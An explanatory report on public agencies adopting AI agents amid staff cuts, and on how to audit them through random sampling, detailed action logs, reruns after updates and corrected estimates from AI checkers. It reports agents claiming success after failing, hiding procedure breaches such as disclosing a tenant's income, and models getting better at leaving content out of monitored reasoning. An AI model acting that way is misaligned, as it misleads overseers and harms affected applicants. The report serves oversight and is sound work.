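The IRS, the US tax agency, reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022 and had 126 in June 2025, most of them still in development. Over the first five months of 2025, the agency lost many of the people who built and oversaw these systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the research unit lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, about 10% of the unit's staff. The team responsible for AI governance lost over three-quarters of its staff, including contractors. A technology team that had supported 11 AI projects lost half its people and paused or suspended support for 10 of the projects.

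The IT department also shrank by 42%, according to FedScoop, as 2,497 employees left and 1,143 moved to the chief operating officer's staff. Such losses can make faults harder to trace even where a contractor runs the system. About 80% of the agency's AI uses involved contracts to some degree, and the procurement office lost over 40% of its staff in 2025. Officials in the research unit then had trouble answering questions about contracts because the people who knew the technical details had left.

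The IRS planned to use more AI despite its reduced workforce. It had not established which skills it needed, and a hiring freeze kept it from recruiting, so it had to rely on training its remaining staff. It agreed with GAO's recommendation to identify its skills gaps and draw up a workforce plan. In February 2026 it also brought back a review in which tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers examine high-impact uses of AI. The review has the right mix of skills, but its experts have to come from the same reduced workforce.

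None of this proves that the IRS now makes more wrong decisions. Some of the lost staff developed AI rather than checking it, and a paused project needs less supervision. But IRS officials said that with fewer enforcement staff, the agency will audit fewer taxpayers and so have fewer results to train or update its models with. A supervisor would also need those results to check whether a model selects the right returns.

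SSA has also shrunk, from about 59,000 employees in 2024 to 52,000 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The office that included its analysts and reviewers had 1,920 employees in 2024 and no longer exists. A new office for risk and quality had 1,861 in 2025. The similar numbers are mildly reassuring, but they don't show whether as many people check decisions as before, because SSA moved functions between offices in several reorganisations.

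The shortage of newcomers is clearer. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that SSA began 2026 with about 50,000 employees, fewer than 850 of whom had joined the federal government within the previous two years. The centre criticises the administration's cuts, but it took the figures from government personnel data. SSA also moved staff, many with no experience of serving the public, to telephone lines after only a few hours of training. With so few people learning the work now, SSA will be short of experienced reviewers in several years.

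The Social Security Administration (SSA) is nevertheless preparing to use more AI. In August, its *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026) invited outside comments on an AI strategy for the agency, which serves 70 million people. According to MeriTalk, SSA was particularly interested in advice on building internal talent, training and governance. A newer project, described in the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*, is meant to flag possible problems in the reasoning of disability decisions, much as Insight did. Social Security Administration (2024) still listed Insight in its inventory of AI uses.

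In some programmes, staff can check only a sample of cases because there are so many. The agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid has about 500 fraud investigators for 4 to 5 million claims a day, or 8,000 to 10,000 claims each, according to FedTech's *The AI Use That's Producing Results for Federal Agencies*. About 250 models pick out suspicious billing, and investigators, lawyers and inspectors spend hours together on the riskiest cases. This is a good use of scarce experts for finding fraud. To learn how much the models miss, however, the agency would have to move some of those experts from suspicious claims to claims the models did not flag.

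State and local offices are often short-staffed already. The Roosevelt Institute reports that one in four public-sector jobs in states like Hawaii was unfilled after the pandemic, and that office assistants and eligibility workers had some of the highest vacancy rates. It also cites a survey in which more than 75% of workers said AI had added to their workload in at least one way. The survey covered workers in general, so the share in benefits offices may differ. But an agency that expects automation to free up staff for reviewing should hire or reassign reviewers before the launch, since the time savings may come late or not at all.

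## What changes when the system is an AI agent?

An AI agent may decide the same case differently on different days, and it may take a dozen actions in a case where a rule-based system would only calculate a result. Its behaviour can change whenever the supplier updates the model behind it. Checks designed for fixed rules don't cover any of this. An agency can still measure how often an agent is wrong by having people review a random sample of its cases. It also has to log and review the agent's actions, and start a new sample after each update. A second AI can do part of the checking but can't replace the human review, because both systems may make the same mistakes.

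### Agents in public offices in 2026

Some of the clearest examples of agents that complete cases come from the United Arab Emirates. In July, Ajman announced the country's first trade licence renewal by an agent. The agent arranges a new tenancy contract with the municipality if the business needs one, then renews the licence. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences without waiting for the holder to ask. The federal government wants to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agents within two years, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) by the state news agency, WAM. WAM reports numbers of services and transactions but no error rates. A national guide from August tells designers to get people's consent before an agent acts and to inform them of what it has done, which gives them a chance to notice mistakes.

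In Germany, agents mostly prepare decisions. Haufe's *Agentic AI Hub-Pilotprojekt des Bundes* describes 20 pilot projects in 19 municipalities between March and June 2026. In Frankfurt, software pre-checks applications for the certificate needed to rent subsidised housing. Haufe reports that turnaround times for complex applications fell by more than 90% in the pilots. The federal digital ministry says a person should always take the final decision, according to netzpolitik.org's article *Maschinen sollen Papierkram erledigen*. A municipality that cuts turnaround times this much should check how long its officials still spend on the agent's draft.

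Applicants may also use AI agents to deal with an agency. Amy Gleason, who heads the U.S. DOGE Service, said in November that federal health staff had no agent tools at work, but that she had used one privately to pursue a tax refund. According to MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services*, the agent found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, uploaded the bill and telephoned the city. The housing agency's log should therefore show whether a tenant or a tenant's agent sent a document.

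Controls on AI agents seem to be lagging behind plans to use them. More than half of US federal agencies plan to pilot agents, but fewer than a third have a documented procedure for shutting one down, according to *AI Agents Are Going to Work at City Hall*, from the trade publication PYMNTS.

### The same case can come out differently

Language models select their words partly at random. Engineers can reduce this randomness by setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always selects the most likely next word, but tiny differences in how the supplier's computers do the arithmetic can still change the result.

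Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. One set of tasks simulated an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. For each task, they calculated a consistency score:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

Here *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all 15 models, including those from 2026, although accuracy had risen a lot over two years. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can do a task in more ways. The agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in a different order each time, which makes it harder to audit them against a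 prescribed procedure. These results come from only two sets of tasks.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) found similar variation in 108 longer professional tasks. Over five identical runs, the result changed between pass, partial credit and fail on 18% to 46% of the tasks, depending on the agent.

A random sample still gives the housing agency a valid error rate, because reviewers check the decisions that the agent actually issued. But rerunning a copy of the case once no longer reliably shows whether an error is systematic. If the agent misreads a certain lease 30% of the time, a single rerun will look fine 70% of the time, and the reviewer will dismiss the error as a one-off. With ten reruns, the chance of missing it falls to about 3%.

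Variation is also unfair in itself. Two neighbours with identical leases and incomes could receive different supplements, which fixed rules would not allow. To measure this variation, the supervisor could run 100 closed cases five times each month in a test environment and count how many cases get different outcomes.

### How a small change in set-up altered the review queue

The way an agency instructs a model can also determine which cases people see. In *Beyond accuracy* (November 2026), Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. The questions dated from 1997 to 2008, and human coders had already labelled them. The model only labelled text, but an agent that handles applications often has to start with a similar step.

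Yorke ran 17 configurations, each a different combination of instructions, examples and answer format. The raw outputs were lost when a cloud environment was deleted, so the analysis covers only the eight configurations whose labels and scores survived. An agency that lost its decision log this way could no longer justify its decisions.

The eight configurations agreed with the human coders on 68.2% to 70.3% of the questions, a difference that chance could explain. Yet 24.3% of the questions received different labels depending on the configuration. In one of them, an MP asked for help for women facing domestic violence and described a refuge in financial crisis. Five configurations put the question under law and crime and three under social welfare, and either answer is defensible. When Yorke ran the default configuration five times without changing it, pairs of runs still disagreed on an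 average of 2.78% of the labels.

Yorke then simulated a common review rule, under which a person checks every answer that scores below 0.99. The score was the highest probability the model gave to any valid topic at a particular point in its output.

| Configuration | Sent to a person | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers nobody would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
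| Model reasons step by step first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

In the default configuration, the rule sent many of the model's wrong answers to people for review. When the model reasoned before answering, the rule let almost all answers through, whether right or wrong. Across all eight configurations, the share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. At the housing agency, that would mean between 90 and 4,100 referrals a month. Officials there can complete 2,400, and the agency's dashboard would show a month with 90 referrals as a success.

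The experiment doesn't prove that reasoning makes models overconfident, because when the model reasoned first, Yorke's program may have read the score before the model had reached its answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake, and the model's errors would still go out unchecked. Yorke also used a single, older model, and no human reviewers took part.

Yorke compared the results with 37 British and EU documents on how public bodies should check AI. The documents generally call for testing and human oversight but mostly let the public bodies choose the measures and thresholds. The British audit offices' guide recommends running the same instructions several times but doesn't specify how much disagreement is too much. A British testing framework gives an illustrative threshold of more than 80% acceptable outputs. Under that threshold, an agency making 10,000 benefit decisions a month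 could pass with almost 2,000 unacceptable ones.

### What the log has to add

For a rule-based system, the log can store the inputs, the rule and the result. An agent also makes *tool calls*, which are requests to other programs, for example to search a register or send an email. *Auditable Agents* (2026) recommends recording each call's name, full contents, output and time, and whether the system's permission rules allowed it. A dashboard that shows only the agent's instructions and its tool names is not enough.

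Suppose the housing agency's agent handles a lease with a missing page:

| Action | What the log stores | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the lease | The file and the pages read | Whether the agent saw the clause on heating |
| Searches the tax register | The exact search and the full reply | Whether the income belongs to the right person |
| Emails the landlord | Recipient, full text, the permission used | Whether the email disclosed the tenant's income |
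| Reads the reply | Sender, full text, attachments | Whether the missing page arrived |
| Changes the rent from €780 to €690 | Both values and the source of the new one | Whether the document supports the change |
| Sends the notice and starts payment | Confirmation from the mail and payment systems | Whether both really happened |

For every case, the log also needs the exact version of the model, its instructions and settings, and the versions of the tools.

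*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, such as research papers and engineering notes. Of these, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use and 37 clearly described monitoring or records of its actions. But a record that an agent called a tool doesn't show who authorised the call, whether anyone checked the result or how an affected person could dispute it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends also storing the instruction behind each action and the authority the agent had at that moment.

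If one agent reads leases and another writes to landlords, each may have a complete log with no record connecting the two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes a chain of records from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry for each handoff between agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping these records coherent.

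An agent with broad access could also damage its own log, either by accident or because an attacker has taken control of the agent. The agency should store the log where the agent can't change or delete entries. It can also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated partly from the previous entry, which makes later changes detectable. Such detailed logs will contain a lot of personal data, including letters from people who never applied for anything, so the agency has to restrict access to the logs.

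### Reviewing actions as well as outcomes

Tests before launch can't cover every route an AI agent might take through a case. Brian Peltier, chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration, told a conference in June that agents are "nondeterministic" and can do unexpected things. According to MeriTalk, he advised agencies to test from the beginning and to keep "sampling in production", which means checking samples of the agent's real work after launch. They should look for unexpected behaviour and, in public-facing services, for attempts to slip the agent malicious instructions.

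Cases that take more actions are also more likely to contain a mistake. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time, about 11% of 12-action cases will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹²). Many of these mistakes will not affect the payment, so a reviewer who checks only the amount will miss them.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such hidden mistakes in simulated customer service. Depending on the agent, between 27% and 78% of the recorded successes concealed a breach of procedure. An agent might, for example, skip a required check and still reach the right result. The percentages should be treated with some caution because Cao and colleagues relied partly on AI judges to find the breaches. At the housing agency, an agent could commit a similar breach by telling the landlord what the tenant earns in order to obtain the correct rent.

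The agency could keep its monthly sample of 400 outcomes and have reviewers read the full record of actions for 100 of them. If this took an extra 30 minutes per case, it would add 600 hours a year, or two-fifths of one reviewer's time. Rare but risky actions need their own sample. If the agent emails landlords in 600 cases a month, the 100 full records will include only about six of those cases, so reviewers could also read another 50 emails chosen at random.

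Ordinary software can check some things in every case. Sediqin and colleagues traced the figures in an agent's answer back to the documents it had read and the calculations it had run. The housing agency could trace the rent figure the same way, and send the case to an official if the figure appears in no document the agent opened. It could also compare each "notice sent" message with the mail system's records, because Sediqin and colleagues found that every agent they tested sometimes claimed success after failing.

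Of 84 results that had counted as passes, only 19 also passed all four further tests: whether regrading confirmed the score, whether the agent had done the work, whether its report was true and whether the result was stable. Fixed rules, without any AI judgment, were enough to reject most of the others. However, tracing figures can miss a number that the agent invents and then runs through a calculation, because it looks like a genuine result.

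### Rerunning old cases after an update

The housing agency reviews 400 decisions a month, so after a year it has reviewed 4,800. If the supplier then replaces the model, those reviews cover a system the agency no longer uses. The agency needs about two more months of reviews to measure the new version's error rate to within one percentage point, and by then the supplier may have released another.

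The agency can get a faster answer by using a fixed set of old cases. It could choose 500 closed cases that cover ordinary applications, small groups such as the self-employed, and every fault it has discovered so far. Officials would agree on the right outcome for each case. Before an update goes live, the agency would run the set through the old and new versions in a test environment that cannot send letters or payments.

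The agency should run each version five times and count the cases that the version gets right every time. With only one run of each, about 14 of the 500 outcomes will differ even when nothing has changed, if identical runs differ as often as Yorke's did. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two settings this way with McNemar's test, counting the tasks that were consistently solved in one setting but not in the other.

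Suppose the old version gets 460 cases right every time and the new version gets 450. Even with a drop this small, the supervisor should check which cases changed. If 15 became unreliable and 5 became reliable, the update probably did some harm, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time if the update made no overall difference. The supervisor should hold back the update and read the 15 cases, which may all involve the same kind of lease.

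Rerunning old cases on a new version is harder with an agent than with fixed rules because the agent's actions affect what happens next. If the old version asked the landlord for page 3 of the lease and the new one asks for the whole lease, the reply on file doesn't match the new request. Officials have to write several possible replies for the test landlord, and real landlords will still reply in ways they didn't expect.

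The agency also has to know when an update happens. Suppliers often offer a model under a general name and may change the version behind it. Yorke used such a name and repeated the runs about five months later, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the configurations from that of changes to the model. An agency should insist on a fixed version in its contract or, failing that, rerun the set every month. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated testing even when the agent stays the same, because the databases and other programs it relies on change too.

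Passing the rerun is not enough to cut back the monthly sample, because the set contains only problems somebody already knew about.

### Why an agent's written reasoning is weak evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the Singapore Consensus recommends that developers log this text. It is worth keeping because it can show a reviewer where to look. However, it may be incomplete or wrong, and a reviewer could easily mistake it for the actual reasons behind a decision.

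The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, warns that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the results. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests managed only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out in normal use.

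Working out a housing supplement is much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so an agent could probably do it without writing anything a reviewer could follow. Even if it writes "the rent excludes heating", that doesn't prove it read the clause. The reviewer has to check whether the agent opened the page and what the page says. For the same reason, the agency should base its explanation to the tenant on the documents, figures and legal rule in the file rather than copy the agent's account.

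### Letting a second AI do part of the checking

A second AI can read the full record of actions in 10,000 cases a month, which is more than people can read. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are now commonly used to review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. These monitors are mainly meant to stop harmful actions in time. An agency can also use an AI checker to find wrong decisions, much as the Social Security Administration's Insight program flags problems in drafts, and to improve its estimate of the error rate.

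The checker flags some correct decisions and misses some wrong ones, so its count is a poor estimate of how many decisions are wrong. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to correct for this with a smaller sample that people have also reviewed.

Suppose the checker flags 3.0% of the month's 10,000 cases. Officials review 500 random cases without seeing its answers and find 2.2% wrong, while the checker flags 3.4% of the same 500. In this sample the checker's figure is 1.2 percentage points too high, so the agency subtracts 1.2 points from its figure for the whole month:

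corrected error rate = 3.0% − (3.4% − 2.2%) = 1.8%

That makes about 180 wrong decisions instead of 300. The result is also lower than the officials' own 2.2%. The checker flagged a larger share of cases in the sample than in the whole month, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more bad cases than usual.

Like any estimate from a sample, the 1.8% has a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(*D*/*n* + *F*/*N*)

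*D* measures how much the checker's and the officials' verdicts differ from case to case, and *n* is the number of cases both reviewed, 500. *F* measures the variation in the checker's flags, and *N* is the number of cases it read, 10,000. Because *N* is so large, the margin depends almost entirely on *D*, and so on how often the checker and the officials disagree.

In the sample of 500, the checker flagged 17 cases and the officials found 11 errors, but these totals don't show how many cases were on both lists. Officials working without the checker would have a margin of 1.3 points. The table shows what the checker adds in three situations:

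| Of the 11 errors, the checker flagged | Correct decisions it also flagged | Margin with the formula above | Margin with a weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | ±1.0 points | ±0.8 points |
| 9 | 8 | ±1.3 points | ±1.0 points |
| 3 | 14 | ±1.9 points | ±1.3 points |

With the basic formula, even a checker that catches 9 of the 11 errors adds nothing, because its 8 false alarms cancel the benefit. A poor checker makes the estimate worse than if the agency had ignored it. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by adjusting how much the checker counts:

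corrected error rate = 2.2% − *w* × (3.4% − 3.0%)

The weight *w* depends on how well the checker's flags match the officials' findings. A weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate of 1.8%, and a weight of 0 leaves the officials' 2.2% unchanged. For the checker that catches 9 errors, the best weight is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 2.0% with a margin of one percentage point. Without a checker, officials would have to review about 835 cases instead of 500 to get that margin. Since each review takes 45 minutes, the checker saves roughly 250 hours of reviewing a month, which is substantial if it costs little to run.

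### Mistakes that both systems make

An AI checker is least useful for errors it shares with the agent. Suppose 120 leases in a month mention heating only in a footnote, and both systems miss the footnotes. The checker flags none of the leases, and its agreement with the agent looks like confirmation that the agent read them correctly.

Yorke's experiment shows how common shared errors can be. All eight configurations agreed with each other but not with the human coders on 191 questions, which made up more than half of the default configuration's disagreements with the coders. Some of the coders' labels may be wrong, but agreement among eight versions of one model is little evidence of who was right. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed. An agency would make its system look better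 in the same way if it left disputed cases out of its error rate.

AI checkers can also accept an agent's claims too easily. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that language models used as judges systematically miss failures that an agent reports as successes. Sediqin and colleagues cite earlier work in which confident wording misled the judges. Given one false claim and one true one, even the best judge would have picked out the false one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The housing agency should therefore give its checker the original lease and the mail system's records, without the agent's closing summary. It could also use a model from a different developer, though Yorke tested only one model, so the experiment doesn't measure how much that would help.

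People can find these shared errors by reviewing a random sample. Officials who read the 500 sampled leases would see about six of the 120 with the footnote, and the chance of seeing none is 0.2%. If they read only the 300 cases the checker had flagged, they would see none of the 120. The flagged cases are also worth reading, but only as a risk-based sample.

The correction also works only if officials decide before they see the checker's flags. If they see the flags first and tend to agree with them, the measured difference between the officials and the checker shrinks, and the "corrected" rate moves towards the checker's own rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues treat the human verdicts as the truth, so any errors the officials miss remain in the result. The agency must still test its reviewers with seeded cases, and it must remeasure the correction whenever the agent or the checker changes.

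Once the checker has performed well for a few months, managers may want to cut the human sample. With 50 reviews a month instead of 500, officials would find about one error, and the margin of error would be around three percentage points, larger than the error rate.
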